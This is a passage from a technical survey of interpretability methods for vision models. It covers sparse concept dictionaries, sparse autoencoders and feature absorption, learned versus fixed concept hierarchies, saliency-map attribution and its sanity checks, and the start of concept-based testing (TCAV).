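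Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, do this without any images. Each head has a fixed matrix that determines what it can copy. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into 64 pairs of directions and gives each pair a strength. The head reads from one direction in a pair and writes to the other. Gentile and colleagues then express the directions as sparse sums of text concepts, after centring them as SpLiCE does. The concepts for one direction were "pink red", "red telephone" and other red things. Those for another were "two girls", "doublepack", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which together suggest the number two.

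Ordinary non-negative matching pursuit reconstructed the directions well but often picked concepts unrelated to each other, even when limited to five. Taking the most similar concepts gave coherent lists that missed much of the content. As a compromise, Gentile and colleagues add a bonus for candidates that resemble the concepts already chosen. Like HCEP's restriction to one path, this bonus makes explanations more coherent whether or not the vector's content is coherent, so coherence alone doesn't show that a description is correct.

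They tested the descriptions by editing the model. For Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs birds with misleading backgrounds, a language model identified the directions whose concepts described backgrounds. Removing them raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1%, so the names match what at least some directions do. Switching off whole heads with TextSpan gave 68.0%. Other edits had much smaller effects, such as gains of 0.3 to 1.0 points when classifying flowers, aircraft and textures. The descriptions also apply to the model as a whole, so they cover what a head can contribute but not what it contributed to a particular photo.

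### One image, two dictionaries

For the class "curly-coated retriever", the main concepts SpLiCE returns from its flat dictionary are "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Together they are a good description of a black retriever with a poodle's curls, but a taxonomy would not allow the combination because no dog is both a poodle and a retriever. HCEP would instead return a path through "dog" and "retriever" to the class itself, and "poodle" would count as an error in support precision.

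| | Flat text dictionary | HCEP's path dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the vectors | CLIP's text encoder | Averages of image embeddings |
| Meaning of an atom | A word or phrase, such as "furry" | The step from a category to one of its children |
| Permitted combinations | Any | One path |
| Labels needed | None for SpLiCE's codes; class labels to train a classifier | Labelled images of every class, and a taxonomy |

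A flat dictionary can describe properties that cut across categories, such as that a photo is black and white, contains lettering, or shows a dog on a sofa. Bhalla and colleagues found codes that included "macro shot" for a close-up and the text on a sign. HCEP can't express any of these separately. Nguyen and colleagues introduce interpretable classification with the example of a cat described as "animal", "furry" and "short muzzle", but their dictionary has no atom for "furry" or "short muzzle". Both would be somewhere in the steps to "mammal" and "cat", along with everything else that distinguishes those categories.

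Although SpLiCE's vocabulary includes adjectives, its codes consist mostly of nouns, and adjectives receive smaller weights. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that a noun can already convey the adjective's meaning, as "lemon" conveys both "yellow" and "fruit".

A path dictionary can represent differences that have no short name. It needs only images from both categories, so it can include the difference between two kinds of merganser even if CLIP's text encoder doesn't represent their names well. Its explanations also always include the general categories. A sparse code over a flat dictionary tends to leave these out, because "animal" adds little to the fit once "retriever dog" is present.

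Restricting the code to one path lowers accuracy. HCEP reaches 65.2% on the full ImageNet training set, far below PCBM-ReD's 84.5% with an encoder of the same size, though the two papers use different training setups.

### Concepts that fit but aren't visible

Flat methods choose a concept because its vector improves the fit, so the thing it names may not be in the picture. For a tiger photo, IP-OMP assigned a positive coefficient to "a Savannah" although the photo didn't show one. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suspect that CLIP associates tigers with that habitat. The code in Liang and colleagues' golf course example includes "a country".

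The list of concepts is part of the problem. Language models asked to describe a class often mention things that no photo can show, such as the taste of a food. Gong and colleagues try to remove these with a rating step, and 39 volunteers rated their explanations as more visible, more accurate and more relevant to the label than those from a plain language-model list. But their published examples still include "a long-handled tool" among the top three concepts for a bassoon, and "an animal with a black-tipped tail" as a top concept for both a rooster and a Tibetan terrier.

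Better reconstruction can make a code less relevant. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights, SpLiCE's codes fitted the embeddings slightly better but matched human captions less well. Gentile and colleagues saw a similar trade-off between fit and coherence.

It is often unclear whether a strange concept is an error in the explanation or a real association in CLIP. SpLiCE returned "doll" for ImageNet's kimono class, although all the photos showed real people. Bhalla and colleagues interpret this as a bias in CLIP or its training captions, but the "doll" vector might only have reduced the error left by the other concepts in the fit. The lilac flowers were easier to verify because someone could look for them in the photos. For "doll", a better test would be to remove that direction from the embeddings and see whether CLIP still recognises kimonos.

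### Label information in the concept scores

A concept score can also contain more information about the label than the concept's name implies, a problem known as concept leakage. Suppose the weight on "furry" averages 0.30 for cats and 0.34 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each group. A classifier with a cut-off at 0.32 would be right about 98% of the time. Its explanation would be "furry", although a person would consider cats and dogs equally furry.

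The main experiments on SpLiCE, IP-OMP, concept refinement and PCBM-ReD don't measure leakage directly, but some of their results are relevant to it. Bhalla and colleagues deleted the concepts "glasses" and "eyewear" from codes for photos of faces. Accuracy at detecting glasses without a trained classifier fell from 88% to 69%, while gender accuracy fell by only one point. If half the test photos showed glasses, 69% is well above chance, so other concepts must have carried some of the information about glasses. With a trained classifier, accuracy at detecting glasses fell to 59%.

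Concept refinement is another possible source of leakage, because it uses class labels to adjust the concept vectors. For example, the vector for "furry" could move towards whatever separates cats from dogs in the training set. Liang and colleagues find that refinement improves accuracy over the same method with fixed vectors, but the gain could come from more accurate concepts, leakage, or both.

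Class labels can even enter an explanation through the concept names. In Gong and colleagues' illustration of their method, the language model first identifies the bird as a gadwall, then lists its visible features. One of their top concepts for a passion flower is "unique corona structures of Passiflora genus", which includes the scientific name for passion flowers.

A simple check would be to replace every non-zero weight with 1 and retrain the classifier. If accuracy fell sharply, the label would depend on the sizes of the weights, which the list of concept names doesn't show. Some of that dependence could be legitimate, since a larger weight might reflect that one animal is furrier than another. Bhalla and colleagues suggest binary weights as future work, and the same check would apply to HCEP's path coefficients.

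## Dictionaries learned from data and the hierarchies in them

HCEP takes its atoms from a taxonomy, and SpLiCE from a word list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its atoms from a large collection of embeddings, so it can include concepts that nobody thought to list. But someone then has to work out what each atom means and whether the general and specific atoms form a hierarchy.

### How an SAE learns its atoms

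An SAE is a small network with two parts. Its encoder turns an embedding x into a sparse code z, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximate embedding x̂:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

D is the dictionary, E is a second matrix, b and c are vectors of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A feature is an atom together with the row of E that computes its coefficient. This coefficient is called the feature's activation, and the feature fires on an image if its activation is above zero.

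Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over many embeddings, while the model that produced the embeddings stays fixed. SpLiCE minimises the same kind of loss, but with a fixed dictionary. Many SAEs drop the penalty on the activations and use a TopK rule instead, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Neither version uses class labels or words. An atom is worth having if it helps to rebuild many embeddings, so properties that recur across the images tend to get atoms of their own.

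A feature is easiest to explain if it fires on only one kind of thing. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik et al., 2025) measures this with a monosemanticity score, the average similarity between pairs of images, with each pair weighted by the product of the feature's activations on the two images. Suppose a feature fires at strength 1 on two cat photos with a similarity of 0.9, and at 0.1 on a truck photo whose similarity to each cat photo is 0.3. The score is (0.9 + 0.03 + 0.03) / 1.2 = 0.8. If the feature fired equally on all three photos, the score would be 0.5.

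Pach and colleagues found that SAEs make individual features of models like CLIP much more monosemantic. However, their monosemanticity score can underrate features for general concepts. A feature for "animal" activates on very different images, so it gets a low score even if it works perfectly.

### Feature absorption

Training a dictionary to use few atoms per embedding discourages hierarchies. Suppose embeddings have two entries, where the first is 1 for every animal and the second is 1 only for cats. A cat is then (1, 1) and any other animal is (1, 0). If the atoms are (1, 0) for "animal" and (0, 1) for what distinguishes cats from other animals, each cat needs both atoms, each with a coefficient of 1.

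An SAE can do better on its training objective by keeping (1, 0) and replacing the other atom with the full cat vector, which is (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1. A cat then needs only one atom, with a coefficient of 1.41. Both dictionaries rebuild every image exactly, but the penalty is lower for the one with the full cat vector. Under a TopK rule, this change frees a place in the code for another atom. The feature that looked like "animal" now fires on all animals except cats.

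Researchers call this failure feature absorption, which *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines as a parent feature failing to fire on part of its child concept. This is essentially the trivial solution that Nguyen and colleagues avoid by using difference atoms. HCEP can't return to that solution because its atoms are fixed before the search begins, whereas an SAE learns its atoms and its training favors that solution.

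Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that a larger dictionary gives general features more opportunities to be absorbed or to split into specific ones. For example, a language model's sparse autoencoder might have separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation.

### WordNet categories in DINOv2

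Despite this pressure, some features do correspond to general categories. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for them in a 40-layer version of DINOv2. Each layer of this network updates a vector called the class token, which comes to summarise the whole image. For each layer, Olson and colleagues trained an SAE with 12,288 features on the class tokens of ImageNet photos.

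For each feature, they listed the ImageNet classes on which it fires and found the smallest WordNet category that contains them all. They then computed two numbers:

- **Coverage** is the number of classes on the list divided by the number of classes in that category.
- **Height** is the average number of steps from the listed classes up to that category.

At layer 24, one feature fired on seven kinds of bird and had a coverage of 0.119, which implies that its category contains 59 classes. Most features at that layer fired either on a single class or on many dissimilar ones. Ninety features at layer 36 had a coverage of 1 and fired on more than one class. Their categories included whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and elasmobranchs (sharks and rays).

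It is interesting that these categories appear at all, since DINOv2 was trained without WordNet or captions. But the 90 features are only 0.7% of the dictionary, and they cover at most about a tenth of the roughly 860 inner categories in ImageNet's part of WordNet.

Full coverage is also harder to reach for large categories than for small ones. ImageNet has two kinds of whale, the killer whale and the grey whale, and a feature that responds only to those two has full coverage. If it also responded to one kind of boat, the smallest category containing all three classes would include most of ImageNet, and coverage would drop to about 0.3%. Classes that look alike are often neighbours in WordNet, so some small categories would probably reach full coverage through appearance alone. Olson and colleagues don't compare their count with one from a shuffled taxonomy, which would show how many do.

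The early layers contained almost no class information. The SAEs reconstructed their class tokens easily with few active features, and linear classifiers trained on them failed. The claim in the paper's discussion that early layers align better with the hierarchy contradicts the paper's own results.

Pach and colleagues similarly report that the features of SAEs trained on CLIP-like models match the iNaturalist taxonomy of species well. Neither result establishes that features along a taxonomy path fire together, as "whale" and "animal" should on a photo of an orca. Several newer SAEs are designed to make this happen.

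### Matryoshka SAEs

The Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries, each of which includes all the atoms of the smaller ones. One version for CLIP reconstructs the embedding from the first 96 atoms alone, then from the first 288, and so on up to all 6,144. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions.

In the cat example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the "animal" atom. Its reconstruction of a cat has a squared error of 2 if the "animal" feature is inactive and 1 if it is active. This difference favors keeping "animal" active on cats during training, even if a larger dictionary contains an atom that could reconstruct the cat embedding by itself.

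Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, nest the number of active features instead of the dictionaries. Earlier SAEs had to trade accuracy against sparsity, either by shrinking all activations or by fixing how many could be non-zero. They train theirs at several sparsity levels at once. For a given image, it might rebuild the embedding from the 64 strongest activations, then from the 128 strongest, and eventually from all of them. The 64 strongest have to approximate the embedding well by themselves, but they can be different atoms for every image, so no part of the dictionary is reserved for general concepts.

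Training an SAE with nested sparsity makes its reconstructions of CLIP embeddings only slightly less accurate. With 64 active features, it left 11.2% of the variance in the embeddings unexplained, compared with 11.0% for an ordinary TopK SAE. The difference was larger on DINOv2, at 23.2% compared with 20.3%.

### Subtracting each atom before choosing the next

An ordinary SAE computes all its activations at once, so a feature's raw activation can't depend on what other features have already explained. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) replaced the encoder with plain matching pursuit, which works like OMP but never refits earlier coefficients. At each step, their MP-SAE chooses the atom in its learned dictionary that has the largest inner product with the residual, then subtracts that atom's contribution. The new residual is orthogonal to the atom just chosen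 but not necessarily to earlier ones, though Costa and colleagues found that it was nearly orthogonal to those too.

Costa and colleagues designed MP-SAE for dictionaries with a property they call conditional orthogonality. Two atoms must be perpendicular if they belong to different levels of the hierarchy, while atoms on the same level may overlap. This is stricter than Park et al.'s theory, which Costa and colleagues say it paraphrases. HCEP's condition applies only between a child's atom and those of its ancestors, whereas conditional orthogonality also requires the atom for "animal" to be perpendicular to the one that separates sports cars from other cars.

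One experiment compared several sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on synthetic data with 20 known concepts. Eleven were parents, and three of these had three children each. Two ordinary SAEs absorbed the parents into their children. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but wrongly made siblings point away from each other. Only MP-SAE recovered both the levels and the relations within them, but it also failed when the concepts on a level were very similar.

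On real embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and another vision transformer, MP-SAE explained more of the variance than the other SAEs with the same number of active features. It can also use more steps at test time than in training, and each extra step lowers the error or leaves it unchanged. A TopK SAE can get worse if its k changes after training. When Costa and colleagues trained on both images and captions, ordinary SAEs mostly learned features that responded to only one of the two, whereas MP-SAE learned many that responded to both.

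Later tests on real models don't support using MP-SAE to find hierarchies. On a language model, it had the best reconstruction but did significantly worse than a TopK SAE on absorption and splitting. The cat example suggests why. If the dictionary contains both "animal" and the full cat vector, their inner products with a cat are 1 and 1.41, so matching pursuit picks the cat atom. The residual becomes zero, and "animal" never fires. Subtraction stops a code from using overlapping atoms, but an explanation often should include both a general atom and a specific one. HCEP also uses subtraction but avoids this problem because its specific atoms leave out what their parents already contain, and its search has to choose the parents first.

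### SAEs with parents and children built in

Gating is a more direct way to build a hierarchy. A child feature may fire only if its parent does, so the parent can't stay silent. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Digging Deeper*, use this rule in a hierarchical SAE with two levels, called HiSAE:

1. A top-level encoder computes activations for general features and keeps the k largest.
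2. Each surviving feature has its own small encoder and dictionary, which keep a few more specific features.
3. The reconstruction is the sum of the contributions from both levels.

A network trained with labels for broad concepts produces a separate vector for each concept, and HiSAE splits these vectors, rather than raw image embeddings, into finer ones. People then look at the images that most strongly activate a feature to decide what it represents.

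The most demanding test used PseudoKitchens-2, a dataset of kitchen scenes whose ingredients come in several variants, such as red apples. Hill and colleagues hid the ingredient and variant labels during discovery, matched the discovered features to them afterward, and then trained a classifier that uses the discovered concepts. They scored its predictions by ROC-AUC, the chance that an image with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, where guessing gives 0.5. The classifier averaged 0.80 on ingredients and 0.79 on variants, so it was about as accurate at the extra level as at the one above.

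Those averages leave out discovered concepts that did not match a hidden label with a ROC-AUC above 0.7, although most of the variants found a match in every run. Of the five datasets, only PseudoKitchens-2 has labels for the lowest level. The complete classifier was 58% accurate on this dataset, compared with 63% for a black box and 57% for an earlier version with one level fewer. Correcting the model's discovered concepts by hand often improved its labels, but some corrections had no effect or made the labels worse.

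Gating guarantees that parent and child features fire together, but not that they are related in meaning. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on GPT-2 small, a language model. A feature that fired on words like "Republican" and "Democrat" counted as the child of one that fired on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", because the time feature was always weakly active on the political words too. Another feature had no clear meaning but fired on 20% of all words, which made it a "parent" of most of the interpretable features.

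Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that both the parent's atom and the child's atom must point towards the true direction of the child concept. They take this direction to be the weights of a linear classifier trained to detect where the child fires. The time atom hardly points towards the direction found for the political feature.

The Tree SAE combines gating with a loss that, like Bussmann and colleagues', requires the upper layers to reconstruct the input without the lower ones. The tree changes during training. Parents with large accumulated errors receive more children, and children that have stopped firing are moved to new parents.

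In tests with 24,000 features, Tree SAE found many more parent-child pairs that met both conditions than the other SAEs did, and it roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption. Siblings fired together less than 3% of the time, so they were not copies of each other. However, the rigid tree left many features permanently inactive, and some pairs still failed the condition on directions. Cao and colleagues tested only GPT-2, so it isn't known whether Tree SAE would do as well on image embeddings.

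### Requirements for a learned hierarchy

Each of these designs came with its own tests, which made the designs hard to compare. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) set out seven requirements that any hierarchy of general and specific features should meet, with a measurement for each.

| Requirement | Measurement |
|---|---|
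| Interpretability | The feature's monosemanticity score |
| Abstractness | Share of parent-child pairs in which the child has the higher monosemanticity score |
| Sibling similarity | Average similarity between the embeddings of the siblings' most typical images |
| Activation implication | When the child fires, how often the parent fires too |
| Activation dominance | When both fire, how often the parent is at least as strong as the child |
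| Frequent refinement | When the parent fires, how often at least one child fires too |
| Conditional correlation | When at least one child fires, the rank correlation between the parent's activation and the strongest child's |

Five photos are enough to show how the last four differ. The numbers are the activations of an "animal" feature and its two children.

| Photo | animal | cat | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
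| Cat, close up | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cat in a garden | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog in a garden | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog, close up | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Horse | 3 | 0 | 0 |

"Animal" fires on both cat photos but only one of the two dog photos, so activation implication is 1 for cat and 0.5 for dog. The close-up of the dog shows ordinary, or "hard", absorption, because the child "dog" fires and its parent "animal" does not.

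"Animal" and "cat" both fire on two photos, and the parent, "animal", is stronger in one of them, so dominance is 0.5. "Animal" fires on four photos and has an active child in three of them, so refinement is 0.75. The horse photo lowers refinement only because the hierarchy has no feature for horses. Grandien and colleagues accept such cases and don't expect refinement to reach 1.

The conditional correlation over the four cat and dog photos is −0.78, because the parent is weakest where the children are strongest. Grandien and colleagues call this pattern soft absorption. The code for the cat close-up would give a reader strong evidence for "cat" but weak evidence for "animal", even though every cat is an animal.

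They checked some of their measurements against a human-made hierarchy, ImageNet's classes and categories, treating membership as an activation of 1. The child had a higher monosemanticity score than its parent in 94% of links, and siblings had an average similarity of 0.86. Members of a class always belong to its parent category, so activation implication holds automatically and this check covers only the requirements on meaning.

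### Results on CLIP and DINOv2

Grandien and colleagues trained six kinds of SAE on image embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2, with 64 active features per image. Besides the TopK SAE, the two Matryoshka designs and MP-SAE, they included two others:

- EWG-SAE divides its atoms into separate groups and penalises some groups less than others for firing.
- H-SAE uses gating. It has 361 parents with 16 children each, and it chooses 32 parents and one child of each for every image. HiSAE draws on this design.

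Only H-SAE has a built-in hierarchy. For the others, Grandien and colleagues drew a link from one feature to another if the first fired in at least 90% of the cases where the second did, weighting each case by the second feature's activation. They found the links on 500,000 images and scored them on 500,000 others. They also removed small isolated groups and features with too many children.

The table shows averages over three training runs on CLIP. Level 1 contains the features without parents.

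| SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Parents | Deepest level | Features at level 3 or deeper | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 3.7 | 80 | 11.0% |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 2.7 | 3 | 13.6% |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 3.0 | 2 | 10.7% |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 5.7 | 1,147 | 11.2% |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 2.0 | 0 | 11.5% |
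| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | – | – | 6.1% |

The TopK SAE has no built-in hierarchy but did surprisingly well. About a third of its features fit into the graph, children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings resembled each other. But its parents rarely had an active child, and the strengths of parents and children were largely inconsistent. EWG-SAE was no better and often slightly worse.

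The two Matryoshka designs had more consistent activations. Nested dictionaries produced mostly vague features, with monosemanticity and abstractness close to chance. Nested sparsity produced specific features that often fired together with their parents, and it was the only design to build a substantial hierarchy below the second level.

Some of that depth may not be real. About 1,700 of the features learned with nested sparsity overlap with a sibling so much that both fire on over half of the images where at least one does. If these features are duplicates, around half of the hierarchy is redundant. The deeper levels were also hardly more specific than level 2, so a long path through this graph may repeat a concept in slightly different forms instead of narrowing it down.

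H-SAE is the clearest example of a hierarchy whose structure doesn't reflect relationships in meaning. Its parents and children fire together by design, but its abstractness was close to zero because the children were almost always less coherent than their parents. One parent represented polluted environments, but its children had no clear connection to pollution, and the images for one of them had nothing visible in common. HiSAE could have the same problem, although its labelled starting point may help it avoid this.

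MP-SAE explained the most variance, but its features fired together so rarely that the 90% rule produced no links. Grandien and colleagues also linked its features by the similarity of their activations, which gave a graph of 504 features. Only 3% of the graph's links ran from a less specific feature to a more specific one, and a parent fired in 12% of the cases where its child did.

The same patterns appeared on DINOv2, whose embeddings are arranged quite differently. The average similarity between two random images is about 0.4 in CLIP and 0.01 in DINOv2. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from how SAEs are trained, not from the embeddings. Nested sparsity also gave the deepest hierarchy on Gemma-4, a multimodal language model.

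Soft absorption was present in every SAE for which they could build a hierarchy. The average conditional correlation was above zero, but each design had many parents that became weaker as their children became stronger. Extending the earlier example shows how this can happen. Let (1, s) be a photo of an animal that looks more like a cat the larger s is. If the cat atom is (0.5, 1), it already contains half of "animal", and the exact code is

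animal: 1 − 0.5s

cat: s

For s = 0.5, the activations are 0.75 and 0.5. For s = 1, they are 0.5 and 1. Any other share of "animal" in the cat atom would also allow a perfect reconstruction with two atoms. A TopK rule limits only how many features fire, so it doesn't favor the clean version, in which the share is zero. The L1 penalty discourages the clean version, because moving part of "animal" into the cat atom lowers the sum of the activations. Matryoshka training makes it harder for a parent to switch off, but it doesn't reliably stop the parent's activation from shrinking.

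Two parts of the evaluation make the hierarchies look better than they are. The 90% rule excludes pairs with much hard absorption before scoring, so high scores for activation implication aren't a finding. The abstractness measure also gives bad parents good scores, because a feature that fires on unrelated images has low monosemanticity and therefore counts as general, just like a true "animal" feature. Cao and colleagues' meaningless parent would pass this test easily. Filtering out features with too many children removes the worst cases, but Grandien and colleagues' examples still include a parent for birds in flight whose children show the moon and plants.

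They suggest that SAEs may need looser sparsity constraints, since a longer code with consistent parents could be more useful than a short one without them.

### Learned hierarchies and fixed taxonomies

Hard absorption can't occur in HB-OMP, because the search reaches a node only through all its ancestors. HCEP is also partly protected from soft absorption, because a parent's coefficient averages 1 over a class's training images if the search finds the right path. But in a single photo, noise can raise a child's coefficient and lower its parent's if their atoms overlap.

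These guarantees hold whether the taxonomy is good or bad. They also apply only to categories that someone has listed, while an SAE isn't limited to those. In one hierarchy from CLIP, Grandien and colleagues found a feature for "pool" with children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. No sensible taxonomy of objects would put these together. CLIP probably groups them because the captions it learned from use "pool" for both a swimming pool and a game. Another feature grouped angels with birds, presumably because both have wings.

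These groups are wrong as explanations of what a photo shows, but they may describe CLIP more accurately than WordNet's categories do, and they could predict mistakes that HCEP's paths would hide. If CLIP confused a billiard table with a swimming pool, an SAE might show the feature they share. HCEP would give a path to only one of them and would not show the connection.

A concept learned from data has no name, and the name it is given can be wrong. One automatic method labelled the feature for birds in flight "asheville", a city in North Carolina. Checking the features usually relies on human categories too. Olson and colleagues compared theirs with WordNet, and Hill and colleagues with hidden labels. Grandien and colleagues used measurements that need no labels, but these don't show whether a person would find a hierarchy meaningful, so the researchers recommend inspecting the features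 as well.

The two approaches could be combined. Grandien and colleagues propose fixing the upper levels of a hierarchy and using an SAE to learn the lower ones. WordNet could supply reliable steps like "animal" and "mammal", and learned features could describe what varies within a class, such as colour, posture or background. HCEP's residual would be a natural place to look for those features.

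## Attribution maps, concept tests and explanations of multimodal models

Dictionary methods explain an image by rebuilding its embedding from concepts, which most other post-hoc methods don't do. Attribution methods mark the parts of an image that influenced its label, and concept tests measure whether a chosen concept, such as stripes, makes a network more likely to predict a class. Models that generate text can also write their own explanations.

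### Attribution maps

An attribution method takes a classifier, an image and a class, and returns a number for each pixel or region. People usually view these numbers as a heat map, or saliency map. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the class score changes when a pixel changes slightly. Four popular methods are more elaborate:

- **Grad-CAM** uses a late layer of the network, where each feature has a value at every position of a coarse grid. It weights each feature by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that feature. The map is the weighted sum of the features at each position, with negative sums set to zero.
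- **Integrated gradients** gradually turns a baseline image, often a black one, into the real image. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change.
- **LIME** hides random combinations of regions, records the class score each time, and fits a linear model to the results. The weights of that model are the attributions.
- **SHAP** compares the score with and without a region, and averages the difference over many combinations of the other regions.

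Integrated gradients and SHAP are "complete", meaning their attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. This is part of their appeal, much as the exact sum along a path is part of HCEP's.

### Sanity checks

A heat map can look convincing without depending on what the network learned. To test for this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. A method that explains what a network learned should produce different maps after either change.

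Simple gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. The maps from integrated gradients were harder to judge. After several blocks of layers had been randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible, but the signs of the values no longer matched the original map. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced similar-looking pictures.

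Later papers sometimes overstate this result. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, by Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, cites it as showing that saliency maps are independent of the model, although two of the tested methods passed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the images, which makes the failures less clear-cut than they seemed. Guided Backprop passed on images that contained several objects but were labeled by only one, and it highlighted the right object. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is correct, because a map can depend on the model and still be wrong.

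### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit, which a model with a single input is enough to illustrate. Let the input be the brightness of one pixel, with a black baseline of 0 and an actual value of 0.8. Two models give these scores:

| Brightness | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
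| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 (the image) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

When a model has only one input pixel, a complete method must assign that pixel the whole difference in score from the baseline, which is 0.4 for both models. The two models therefore get the same attribution, even though brightening the pixel raises model A's score and lowers model B's.

The theorem covers all methods that are complete and "linear". Here "linear" means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. For any two behaviours near an image, a sufficiently flexible class of models, such as neural networks, contains a model with each behaviour, and the two models have the same attribution. A rule that uses only the attribution to tell which behaviour a model has therefore can't be guaranteed to do better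 than a coin flip.

This is a worst case, and trained networks might do better. Bilodeau and colleagues also averaged over the models ax² − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. If the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign for about 31% of these models. Their printed result is a range of 25 to 50%, but it holds only under a condition they don't state, such as a baseline that averages zero. If the baseline were always 0.8, the sign would be wrong for 2% of the models.

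They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the score and whether the score depended on the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. On the three image datasets, simple gradients and LIME were also close to guessing. But each feature in the image experiments was a single pixel, which rarely matters much to an image classifier. People read heat maps by region, and these experiments don't test whether a map finds the right region.

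Nguyen and colleagues cite both this work and the sanity checks as reasons to prefer models that are interpretable by design. The theorem does not apply to HCEP's classifier, because the classifier is a linear function of the path coefficients and all the tested attribution methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. This exception does not cover the encoder, which is not linear.

Retraining a model can also change its explanations. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. If two equally good models rely on two correlated features in opposite order, a faithful ranking has to differ between the models, but a stable one has to stay the same. Leaving the pair unranked would avoid the conflict but make the ranking incomplete. Neighbouring pixels are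 strongly correlated, so heat maps that differ between retrained networks may each be correct.

### Attribution on current networks

Researchers developed most attribution methods on convolutional networks, which process an image by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Many current models, including the CLIP encoder used by HCEP, are vision transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 methods on eight networks of both kinds, using 1,000 ImageNet photos with outlined objects.

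A common test checks whether the brightest pixel of a heat map falls inside a box around the object. Grad-CAM scored 100% on three of the networks, but a random pixel would score about 60% because the boxes are large. A stricter test measures how much of the map's intensity falls within the object's exact outline. Grad-CAM scored between 51 and 60% on the same three networks, and the average object covers 18% of the photo. It scored 56% on an ordinary vision transformer, the closest match to CLIP's encoder, but 27% on one efficient transformer with a different attention mechanism.

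Rankings of the methods on different networks had an average correlation of 0.35, so a method that works well on one network may not work well on another. These tests also assume that the network relies on the object. If it recognises boats by the water, a faithful map would highlight the water and score badly.

Nishankar and colleagues also measured faithfulness directly by changing random sets of pixels and correlating the change in the output with the attributions of those pixels. The average correlations were all close to zero, between −0.07 and 0.09. These values reflect the limits of the test more than the quality of the methods, because each set had only 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, less than half a per cent, and each correlation used only 20 sets. Correlations computed from 20 unrelated pairs of numbers would scatter by about 0.23, and the measured scatter was 0.22 to 0.25.

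Removing larger parts of the image gives a clearer result. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) studied a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches from most to least important according to each attribution method and recorded the model's confidence throughout. A lower average confidence means the method found patches the model needed.

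| Way of removing patches | Random order | Grad-CAM order |
|---|---|---|
| Paint them black | 0.355 | 0.347 |
| Exclude them from the transformer's computation | 0.512 | 0.336 |

Blacking out patches damages the prediction wherever they are, because the model never saw such values in training, so this test can barely distinguish Grad-CAM from a random order. Transformers can also skip patches entirely, and with this cleaner removal Grad-CAM does far better than random. The study covers only one model, with 57% accuracy on 116 test scans, but it is good evidence that a heat map can identify regions the model uses.

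### Testing one concept at a time

A heat map can show that a zebra's body mattered without showing whether the reason was its stripes or its shape. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a test for such questions, called TCAV:

1. Someone collects photos that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random photos.
2. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in a hidden layer. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the striped photos, is the concept vector v.
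3. For each zebra photo, the method computes ∇h · v, where ∇h is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the hidden layer. A positive value means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the score.
4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos with a positive value.

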